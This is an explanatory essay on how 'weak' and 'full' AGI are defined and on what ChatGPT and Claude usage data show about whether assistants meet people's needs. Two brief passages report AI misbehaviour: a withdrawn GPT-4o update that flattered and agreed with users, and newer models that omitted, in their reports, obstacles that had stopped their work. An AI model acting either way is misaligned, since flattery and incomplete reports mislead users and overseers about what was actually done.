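# Weak AGI, full AGI and how to judge claims of progress

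## What "weak AGI" and "full AGI" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at about human level. Cognitive tasks are those that require thinking, learning, language or planning rather than a body. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Some writers say AGI has already arrived.

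People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived often mean different things by the term. They differ on how wide a range of tasks a system must handle and which humans it must match. Weak AGI is a general system that performs many cognitive tasks at roughly the level of a typical human but has gaps, such as poor memory or no lasting learning. Full AGI is a system that covers the whole range of human cognition, including what only the most capable people achieve. A system can qualify as weak AGI and still fall far short of full AGI, so judging the claim that "AGI is here" requires knowing which one the speaker means.

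The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Some of that 69-year gap is economic, since full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work. Sarma and colleagues add that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

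### Where the term came from

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher who used it in a 1997 paper on military technology. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. The people who later popularized the phrase did not know of his paper.

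In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in 2002 or so he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues date this to 2001. In the book, AGI meant systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems, and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were made. This definition doesn't compare AGI with people, whereas Gubrud's does, without specifying which people.

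In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg explained that he had meant "AGI" to name a field of study. Typical systems of the time played poker or turned text into speech, and he wanted a name for the older ambition of building a machine that could reason, talk, do mathematics and write poetry. People online soon began using the term for a kind of machine and asking when it would arrive. That use required a definition, and Legg conceded that perhaps he should have supplied one.

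### "Weak" and "narrow"

Goertzel avoided the existing phrase "strong AI" because the philosopher John Searle had used it in 1980 for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Searle used "weak AI" for the contrasting view that the computer is only a tool for studying minds. Goertzel also disliked calling existing systems "weak", since the chess computer Deep Blue was a rather strong player. Popular writing has since added to the confusion by using "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI.

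The term "weak AGI" is unrelated to Searle's question of whether a machine can have a mind. A machine that could do everything the most capable people can do would be full AGI even if it had no mind. "Levels of AGI" (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, defines AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. The definition leaves out consciousness because scientists have no agreed way to detect it in a machine.

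"Narrow" is the more troublesome word, because people apply it to three different situations:

- Engineers built the system for one kind of task. AlphaGo plays Go and AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, and neither can draft a letter. This is narrow AI in the proper sense, the opposite of AGI.
- A company restricts a general system when it sells it. An airline might allow its chatbot to discuss nothing but bookings. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its products' default setting would probably be "quite constrained", though users could easily change it.
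- People use a general system for only a few things, like someone who opens ChatGPT for recipes and never for anything else.

If today's assistants are narrow at all, it is only because of product restrictions or habit. By assistants we mean chat and agent products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which ordinary people use by asking in plain language. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), contrasts language models with landmark systems from the Perceptron to AlphaFold, each trained for a particular purpose. Language models were also trained for a purpose, but they turned out to be useful far beyond it.

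A person's experience of an assistant is therefore a poor guide to its breadth. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition of AGI should rest on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it to do so. For example, they judged DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, expert at making pictures but thought it might be only competent in practice, because most users found it hard to write prompts that produced its best images.

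### Four schemes and their bars

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post by Lenthall-Cleary on the forum LessWrong, has the most fine-grained set of labels. "Baby AGI" can solve unfamiliar problems at a level well inside the human range, even if below average. Lenthall-Cleary thinks it already exists, and dates it to GPT-4 or one of the early models trained to reason at length. "Weak AGI" reasons at human level but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to learn as it goes. "Strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer.

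On Legg's own scale, an artificial agent reaches "minimal AGI" when it can do the cognitive tasks we expect of people in general, and no longer fails at them in ways that would surprise us in a person. In December 2025, he thought this was probably about two years away. He said the systems of the time spoke some 150 languages but were poor at learning a new job over weeks, and unreliable at judging which of two cars in a picture was bigger when one was further away. "Full AGI" also includes the rest of human cognition, such as the ability to develop new theories in physics and compose great symphonies. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) goes beyond full AGI. Legg has tried several times to define it but hasn't been satisfied with the results.

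Gordon Worley set a much lower bar in *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from late February 2026 about the models released that month. His "minimum viable AGI" has to reason about new problems, make plans, pursue goals (including intermediate goals it sets itself), and be flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. He acknowledges that this omits much of what people usually expect of AGI, such as solved continual learning, perception through every sense, and a robot body. The models could not make a peanut butter sandwich, for example, which Worley attributes to the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

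The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has also used a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. More recently, it seems to have become less interested in the term. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year give AGI less prominence than the charter did.

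| Label | Who is compared | How broad the tasks are | Where the bar lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenthall-Cleary: baby AGI | People in general, including those below average | Solving unfamiliar problems | Well inside the human range |
| Lenthall-Cleary: weak AGI | The average person | Reasoning, with possible gaps in memory, perception and learning | Human level at reasoning |
| Lenthall-Cleary: strong AGI | The average person | Everything that person can do on a computer | Average level throughout |
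| Legg: minimal AGI | People in general | All the cognitive tasks people can typically do | No failure that would surprise us in a person |
| Legg: full AGI | The ablest people | The whole of human cognition | Equal to the most extraordinary human work |
| Legg: ASI | All people | At least as general as AGI | Far beyond human reach, with no exact line |
| Worley: minimum viable AGI | "A human", no group stated | Most human tasks | A meaningful attempt |
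| OpenAI: AGI | "Humans", no group stated | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans, with high autonomy |

Writers use different labels for similar levels of AI. Lenthall-Cleary's "strong AGI" and Legg's "minimal AGI" mean nearly the same thing, a system with no important gaps compared with an ordinary person, so a writer who says strong AGI does not exist yet would agree with one who says even minimal AGI does not. Lenthall-Cleary's "weak AGI" has no place on Legg's scale, because Legg does not count a system with such gaps as AGI. Lenthall-Cleary would call a machine on a par with the best humans "weak ASI", while Legg would call it "full AGI". Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, remark that a system at human-expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. The forecasting site Metaculus also runs questions on "weak" and "strong"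 AGI, with its own criteria.

"Full" is also ambiguous. Legg's full AGI differs from his minimal AGI mainly in quality, rising from what people can typically do to what Einstein or Mozart could. On the scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the last step is an increase in breadth, from a level 4 system that operates across most human cognitive domains to a level 5 system that can cover all of them.

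Researchers have read one sentence in OpenAI's charter as setting two different bars for AGI. Sarma and colleagues take it to mean doing most economically valuable work "at or above human level". Morris and colleagues match it to a system that performs as well as the top one per cent of skilled adults. The charter supports either reading, since "outperform humans" does not specify which humans.

Worley's wording has a different weakness. Because it uses the word "attempt", a system that tries most tasks and fails at many of them would qualify. One commenter on his post objected that the models' competence fell off steeply outside programming. Another argued that AGI is the opposite of narrow AI and so can have no exceptions. Under that rule, a system is narrow if there is a single computer task that a typical human can do and it cannot. The rule is easy to apply, but it puts an assistant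 that handles thousands of kinds of request in the same class as a Go program, and the word "general" came into use to distinguish the two.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues avoid that result by scoring performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Their grid has columns for narrow and general systems and rows for levels of performance.

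Level 0 is software with no AI. A level 1 system, "Emerging", equals an unskilled human or does somewhat better. A level 2 system, "Competent", reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. Level 3, "Expert", starts at the 90th percentile, and level 4, "Exceptional" ("Virtuoso" in an earlier version of the paper), starts at the 99th. A level 5 system, "Superhuman", outperforms everyone. By 2023, the narrow column already had examples at every level, from simple rule-based programs at the bottom to the Grammarly spelling checker (Expert), Deep Blue (Exceptional) and AlphaFold (Superhuman).

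A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few brilliant results do not raise it. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated these models level 1, "Emerging AGI", and listed no general system at a higher level. That rating is now out of date as a description of what the models can do, though Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that a 2025 update of the paper kept it.

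The grid is still useful for describing jagged systems, which are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find no harder. Genewein and colleagues list recent results from the most expensive AI runs, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In the same paper, they call current models "not yet general enough" for AGI, which they set at the Competent level. These two statements would look contradictory on a single scale of intelligence, but the grid rates performance and generality separately, so a system can perform superbly at some tasks without being general enough for AGI.

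The grid leaves open two questions that affect any verdict based on it. The first is what share of tasks a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect it to be very high but below 100 per cent, because individual people are uneven too, and they decline to give a figure. The second is whom to compare the system with. Their percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. Genewein and colleagues equate "Competent AGI" with the median human, which is a lower bar for skills that few people have. Most people don't know the rules of chess, for example, so the median human would lose to almost any club player. A commenter on Lenthall-Cleary's post raised this example and proposed using the median human after a month's training. Lenthall-Cleary accepted the idea but replaced the month with "appropriate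 training".

### Definitions that exclude most people

Lenthall-Cleary argues that many definitions of AGI measure something other than general intelligence. They require AGI to do anything a human can do on a computer, which is a higher standard than it sounds because human ability varies enormously. If "a human" includes Einstein, the machine has to match Einstein at physics, and by the same logic the best programmer at programming and the best novelist at fiction. Nobody has ever been world-class at everything, so almost all people would fail this definition, even though they are our standard examples of general intelligence.

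Lenthall-Cleary also objects that such definitions mislead the public about how fast the field is moving. Writers present AGI as the human-level milestone, then call it distant because machines fall short of a level that hardly any human reaches. Anyone who wants a name for the higher bar can use "superintelligence". Legg defends his low minimum on similar grounds, arguing that many people could not meet a much higher one.

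One commenter argued the opposite of the title, that a definition including most humans is the bad one. On this view, the interesting things humanity does depend on abilities that most humans lack. For about fifteen years before language models, people who wrote about the dangers of AGI meant a machine that had those abilities and could threaten humanity. Readers of that literature who hear that AGI has arrived will think of that machine. Baby AGI has little bearing on those dangers, so the commenter would not call it AGI.

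Lenthall-Cleary replied that the literature mostly used another word. Nick Bostrom's book on the subject is called *Superintelligence*, and the scenario *AI 2027* attributes human extinction to ASI. The reply is fair for those two works, but it answers the point about readers less well, because readers infer a word's meaning from the context it appears in. Legg's recollections support the commenter here. He said some people thought of AGI from early on as something decades away that would transform society, and so came to define it by that transformation.

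The origins of the term do not settle the matter either. Legg and Goertzel wanted a word for breadth, and their usage does not require genius. But Gubrud's machine had to be usable in almost any operation that needs a human mind, and some of those operations need an exceptional one. The dispute is easier to handle if the different properties are separated. *Broadly human level, cognitively complete AGI*, another LessWrong post, proposes doing this. It counts language models as AGI because they are artificial, general and intelligent. But it says they are not yet "broadly human level", and not "cognitively complete" because they lack some human faculties or have them out of proportion. Someone who denies that AGI exists is usually denying one of those two further properties.

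A more radical criticism is that no comparison with humans can work. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no definite meaning because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way. Goertzel grants much of this in his account of how the term arose, writing that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. The criticism counts against any claim of "human-level" AI that doesn't specify which people and which tasks it means. It has less force against claims that specify both, since one system can do more kinds of things than another even if neither can do everything.

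Sarma and colleagues observe that a system could pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion without meeting any definition of AGI. Conversely, a system that meets a modest definition might do everything an average office worker does and still lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries many safety researchers.

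## What people ask assistants to do, and how often it works

Someone could argue that today's assistants already count as weak AGI because they do most of what people ask. The argument depends on what people ask for and how often they get it. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that run the assistants, since they hold the conversation records.

### The ChatGPT usage study

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of everyday requests. The researchers, from OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, sampled one user message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. In July 2025, about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week.

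Nobody on the team read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model, GPT-5 mini, then assigned each message to a category. The model also received up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a request such as "10 more" can't be understood without them.

Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Practical guidance, at about 29%, is advice fitted to the person asking, such as tutoring, how-to instructions or a workout plan. Seeking information means asking for facts that are the same for everyone, like the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, and is a close substitute for a web search. Writing includes drafting emails and documents, but about two thirds of it was work on text the user had supplied, such as editing, summarizing or translating. By mid-2025, writing and seeking information each made up 24% of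 use.

Some uses that attract a lot of attention made up a small share of messages. Computer programming accounted for 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, while tutoring and teaching made up one in ten. In *Harvard Business Review* a few months earlier, Marc Zao-Sanders had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. But he worked from online posts and articles he collected by hand, which Chatterji and colleagues think gave an unrepresentative picture.

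The study also sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice to understand something or make a better decision. "Doing" means requesting output, such as a rewritten email, a table or a program. "Expressing" is neither, as when someone shares a feeling. Asking and doing were equally common in July 2024. By late June 2025, asking had risen to 51.6% of messages and expressing to 13.8%, while doing had fallen to 34.6%. At work, however, about 56% of requests were doing, and most of those were for writing. Outside work, then, people mostly want information or advice, and it is harder to tell whether advice was good than whether a program runs.

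The model sorts messages into these categories about as reliably as people do. Chatterji and colleagues had people label 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared their labels with the model's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The model's agreement with the most common human label was 0.83 on whether a message was about work, 0.74 on whether it was asking, doing or expressing, and 0.56 on its topic. The people agreed with one another less than this on all three. Most of the mix-ups over topic were between information and practical guidance, so those two categories are hard to tell apart.

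### Requests in 2026

OpenAI now publishes similar counts as a running series, *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers July 2024 to September 2026. The underlying files contain classifications of a million messages a month, made with the same written instructions as the 2025 study. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews all 24 files. Practical guidance has been the largest topic every month since March 2025, and was at 28.1% in September 2026. Over the whole period, writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4%, and help with programming, mathematics and data fell from 13.5% to 4.6%. Images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%.

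Information accounted for 20.2% of ChatGPT messages in September, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). The three leading topics therefore add up to about 70% of messages, down from 77% in July 2024. The share of requests related to work also fell, from 51.6% to 32.2%. On the Free plan, about three quarters of requests were unrelated to work (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*).

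Any single share could be off by several percentage points. The 2025 study put information at 24% of use by mid-2025, but Signals gives 18.3% for June of that year. Search Engine Journal found no explanation in OpenAI's release. Sampling may explain the gap, since the study took only one message from each conversation and averaged its shares over 28 days. The trends are more trustworthy, because both series show writing falling and information rising.

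OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as they are outside work. The range of work people use it for is also widening slowly. In the 74 countries with complete data, the ten most common work activities made up an average of 51.1% of classified work messages in the third quarter of 2026, down from 56.0% in early 2025.

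Individual users broaden their requests too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of accounts opened from October 2025 onwards. After six months, people sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. The second figure is a running total, which can only go up, so it does not mean that people do twice as many kinds of task in any given month.

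Claude's users ask for a different mix of tasks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Claude classifies samples of its own conversations. The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), found that 35% of conversations on the Claude.ai chat site in February 2026 involved computing or mathematical tasks, mainly coding. Personal use made up 42%, up from 35% three months earlier.

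In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations most often produced explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal requests rise from around 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests peak at about 6 p.m., and requests for sleep advice at about 5 a.m.

### What the counts leave out

The ChatGPT figures cover adults using personal accounts. They exclude enterprise plans and people who opted out of having their messages used for training. The 2025 study also excluded anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in. Signals leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

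Coding is the most important omission, because programmers have changed tools. Chatterji and colleagues suggested that technical help was shrinking on ChatGPT because programming had moved to coding agents and to the API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own software. Anthropic reports such a move among its own users. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in its API traffic. The 4.6% for technical help on ChatGPT is therefore a poor guide to how much programming people hand over to AI.

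Counting user messages also gives a long chat more weight than a long agent task. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median session that produced a blog post or article in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had one human prompt. An agent might work for hours on that prompt, but it would still count as one message.

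Usage data can't include the requests people never make, either because a task doesn't occur to them or because they expect the assistant to fail. It therefore misses part of the capability overhang, which is the gap between what a system can do and what its typical users have it do.

### How users react to the answers

Chatterji and colleagues judged answers by how users reacted, because checking a million answers for accuracy would be a huge job. They had GPT-5 look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message and label each exchange good, bad or unknown. They have not published the prompt for this "interaction quality" classifier, but "Thanks, that worked" would presumably count as good and "No, I asked for a table" as bad.

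In late 2024, good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones, so about one in four of the exchanges rated good or bad went badly. By July 2025, good exchanges were more than four times as common as bad ones, and the share that went badly had fallen below one in five.

The ratio of good to bad exchanges varied a lot by topic. From May 2024 to June 2025, it averaged above 7 for self-expression, which includes chitchat, role play and talk about relationships, so fewer than one rated exchange in seven went badly. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help, where 27% went badly, and 1.7 for multimedia, where 37% did. Those were the two lowest ratios, so fewer than 27% went badly in each of writing, information and practical guidance. Asking also earned good ratings more often than doing.

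These averages cover several models. The sample began two days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o and ended before GPT-5. The multimedia average covers ten months before ChatGPT got GPT-4o's image generator and three months after. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, so the 37% figure may be well out of date. The Signals files cover topics, users and places but do not update the ratio.

The measure is weak. The classifier agreed with human labellers at a kappa of 0.14, not far above chance, and the labellers agreed with one another at 0.20. The labellers, who saw the user's messages but not the assistant's reply, found it hard to tell from the next message whether a user was content. The classifier also chose "bad" slightly less often than the labellers did.

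Chatterji and colleagues then compared the labels with clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They used about 60,000 exchanges in which the user had clicked a button and then written another message. Of those clicks, 86% were thumbs-up. After a thumbs-up, the classifier was 9.5 times as likely to label the exchange good as bad. After a thumbs-down, it was about equally likely to label the exchange good or bad, so about half of those labels were wrong.

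The good-to-bad ratio also leaves out exchanges labelled unknown. In the button data, about half of these had a thumbs-down, compared with 14% of exchanges overall. If the same is true of ChatGPT generally, the exchanges left out went worse than those counted. The ratio misses the last exchange of every conversation too, because no message follows it, and people stop both when they have what they need and when they give up.

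Most of these faults make the ratio look too good, although people who click feedback buttons may not be typical users. The ratio is better evidence of differences in success between topics than of an exact failure rate of one in five.

### Success as Claude rates it

For the January edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude judge whether it had completed the user's task in conversations from 13 to 20 November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Claude rated 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API samples as successful. Each API sample is a single prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so the API figure mostly leaves out corrections that the user and Claude made later.

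Claude rated 78% of conversations about personal life and everyday tasks as successful, compared with 61% of those about software development. It also estimated that users needed help less often with the personal requests, 96% of which they could have managed by themselves, compared with 82% of the software requests.

Longer tasks failed more often. In the API data, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. The decline was much slower on Claude.ai, perhaps because users there can break a long task into steps and correct errors as they go. Accounting for failures also lowered Anthropic's estimate of how much Claude could add to annual labour productivity growth, from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points.

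Claude was marking its own work, which is an obvious weakness. The company compared the ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts from users who had sent feedback. It calls its new measures "directionally accurate", meaning they can show which of two groups does better but not exactly how well either does.

A deeper problem is that users choose which tasks to give Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect it to fail, the success rate overstates how well Claude would do on tasks picked at random. Users may also bring harder problems when a better model arrives, so, as Anthropic points out, the observed rate might not improve even though the model has. Success in everyday use is therefore a poor measure of progress from one model to the next.

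The user's skill also seems to matter. In the February 2026 data, people who had had an account for at least six months succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 when Anthropic also controlled for the model, country and purpose. Experienced users may have learned how to ask, but the gap could also arise because people who got poor results left before six months.

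Users report better results in surveys. Of the roughly 9,700 people in Anthropic's spring 2026 survey, 86% said AI had made them faster at work and 69% said it had improved the quality of their work. These respondents were the people for whom the product was most likely to work. They were regular Claude users who chose to answer, and about 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

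The two companies' results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's classifier detected a user's reaction to one reply, while Claude judged whether a task was complete. In both sets of results, technical work went worse than average.

### A satisfied user can still have a wrong answer

A user's reaction shows whether they liked an answer, but it shows whether the answer was right only if they can tell. Someone who asks for a shorter email can judge the result by reading it, but someone who asks whether a chest pain is serious usually doesn't know enough to check the reply.

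Training a model to please its users can widen the gap between how satisfied they are and how often its answers are correct. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too ready to flatter users and agree with them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

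Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether language models help people make medical decisions in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024, while a control group used any source they liked.

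Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and sometimes failed to act on correct suggestions.

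A lack of medical knowledge in the models was therefore not the main obstacle to finding the condition. Blaming the participants would overlook part of a doctor's job, which is to draw the relevant facts out of a patient who does not know which ones matter. An assistant that has the knowledge but cannot do this lacks an important ability, and a test that includes a complete description of the case will not detect that. Models released since may ask better questions, but a trial of 2024 models cannot show whether they do.

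News is another area where users can rarely check what they are told. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. The answers came from the versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity available in late May and early June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Gemini had the highest rate, 76%, largely because of poor sourcing.

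The 45% includes faults other than factual errors. The most common fault was in sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, and an answer can give the right fact with a missing or misleading source. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%, which is closer to what most people mean by a wrong answer. News is also harder than much of what people look up, because the facts keep changing. ChatGPT's information category includes recipes and shopping questions, which the audit did not cover.

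Errors are especially hard to notice when an assistant does not report them. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two new OpenAI models in November 2026. They scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had stopped them doing the work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex made these omissions much rarer. The tests do not show how often this happens in everyday use. But a user who gets a plausible report that does not mention the missing file may well reply "thanks", and a classifier that rates exchanges by users' reactions would count the exchange as good.

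### Whether "most needs are met", by type of request

The table combines each topic's share of ChatGPT messages, from Signals, with the bad share implied by the ratios in Chatterji and colleagues. The last column is a judgement about how easily an ordinary user could spot a failure.

| Type of request | Share of messages, September 2026 | Rated exchanges that went badly, May 2024 to June 2025 | Can the user spot a failure? |
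|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.1% | Under 27% | Often only after acting on the advice |
| Writing | 21.4% | Under 27% | Usually, by reading the text |
| Seeking information | 20.2% | Under 27% | Only by looking elsewhere |
| Multimedia | 8.8% | 37% | Usually at once, for a picture they asked for |
| Technical help | 4.6% | 27% | Often, by running the code |
| Self-expression and everything else | 16.9% | Under 13% for self-expression | Often there is no right answer |

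The claim that assistants meet most needs is strongest for writing. Most writing requests concern text the user already has, so the user judging the result knows what it should say. The main exception is translation into a language the user cannot read. For self-expression, much of what users want is a reply they like, although the GPT-4o episode showed that a pleasing reply may not be a good one.

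Multimedia and technical help have the worst ratings, perhaps partly because their failures are easy to see. Users are more likely to complain about a program that crashes than about a wrong date in a history answer, so these topics might have more reported errors without having more actual errors. Even at the old rates, users were satisfied with most of the rated exchanges. The chat data are little help in judging long coding jobs, for which tests where experts grade finished work are better evidence.

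The claim is hardest to assess for information and practical guidance, which together make up nearly half of all messages. Users were content in more than 73% of rated exchanges, but they often could not tell whether the answer was right. The independent checks cover only news and health, with models from 2024 and 2025. In the news audit, 80% of answers had no major accuracy problem, which is compatible with most answers being accurate. In the medical trial, most people did not reach the right conclusion even with a model's help.

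## Whether meeting today's requests is enough

If assistants already meet most people's requests, it may seem that most people have little use for anything better. Set out in steps, this sufficiency argument runs:

1. Most requests belong to a few ordinary kinds.
2. Today's assistants handle requests of those kinds.
3. A request that an assistant already handles gains nothing from a more capable model.
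4. So full AGI would add little for most users.

The usage data support the argument's first step, since three topics make up about 70% of ChatGPT messages. The second step is sound for most writing but uncertain for information and advice, where users often can't tell whether an answer is right. The third is open to dispute. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that people will keep asking for the same things.

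### Why extra capability might go to waste

Rushworth points out that many problems need only a fixed amount of intelligence. For example, someone who never loses at noughts and crosses would not do better by becoming a genius. Many everyday requests are like this. A message moving a dentist's appointment can hardly be improved once it is clear and polite.

Kording's *Intelligence saturation* gives a different reason to expect diminishing returns. If physical inputs stay fixed, adding intelligence eventually stops raising output. For example, a factory with better control software still needs robots, and a new drug still needs trials on people.

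In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the business scholar Clayton Christensen described a similar limit in markets. He argued that manufacturers often improve a product faster than their customers' needs grow. Once the product does more than customers can use, they stop paying for further improvement and choose by reliability, convenience or price. His best-known example was the hard disk. In the late 1980s, makers of desktop computers switched to a smaller drive that cost more per megabyte, because it held enough and took up less room.

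Sam Altman seemed to think in August 2025 that chat had reached this point. "The models have already saturated the chat use case," he told reporters, according to Futurism. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* reports that he expected little further improvement in chatbots and that OpenAI was betting on agents that do complex tasks over long periods. He said this just after GPT-5's troubled launch, when he had good reason to draw attention to future products.

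If Christensen's account fits AI, users should see little difference between models, and buyers should drift towards cheaper ones.

### Whether users can tell models apart

Awan, Munaf and Noor surveyed users of AI chat products in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), recruiting mainly through Reddit and professional networks. They found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction between Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, although their developers differ greatly in size and funding. About 82% of those who gave complete answers used two or more products.

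This is weak evidence that the products are equally good. Only 59 people in the main sample used Claude and 58 used DeepSeek, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. People also rated products they had chosen themselves, and habit seems to have affected their ratings. Those whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who came to it from a competitor.

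Differences between models are easier to see with two answers side by side, a comparison that someone who uses a single assistant never makes. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt and receive answers from two unnamed models. They vote for one answer, call a tie or reject both. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They estimate that a model drawn from the last month would score about 78% against one drawn from the first. Voters could therefore detect 15 months of progress without knowing which model was which.

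People's preferences also depend on style. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes a test in which people tended to prefer GPT-3.5's replies to those of GPT-4o, a later model that does better on most benchmarks. In 60 turns of conversation where the two models' scores differed, the researchers found GPT-4o wordier and less engaging. A user can notice a new model and dislike it for reasons unrelated to what it can do.

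### Whether buyers settle for cheaper models

Some of the best evidence on price comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to models from many companies. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that the share of OpenRouter traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in a week of January 2026 to 23% in a week of July, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, saving several million dollars. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

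The four companies' share fell because the use of other models grew much faster than the use of their closed models. Use of those closed models still nearly tripled over the same six months, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, so the fall in share alone doesn't show that customers are settling for "good enough".

A cheaper model isn't necessarily worse than the one the buyer had before. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of intelligence on OpenRouter had fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Firms used some of the saving to buy better models. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a passage from the study quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. If extra capability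 had been worthless to these firms, they could have kept the old level and spent less.

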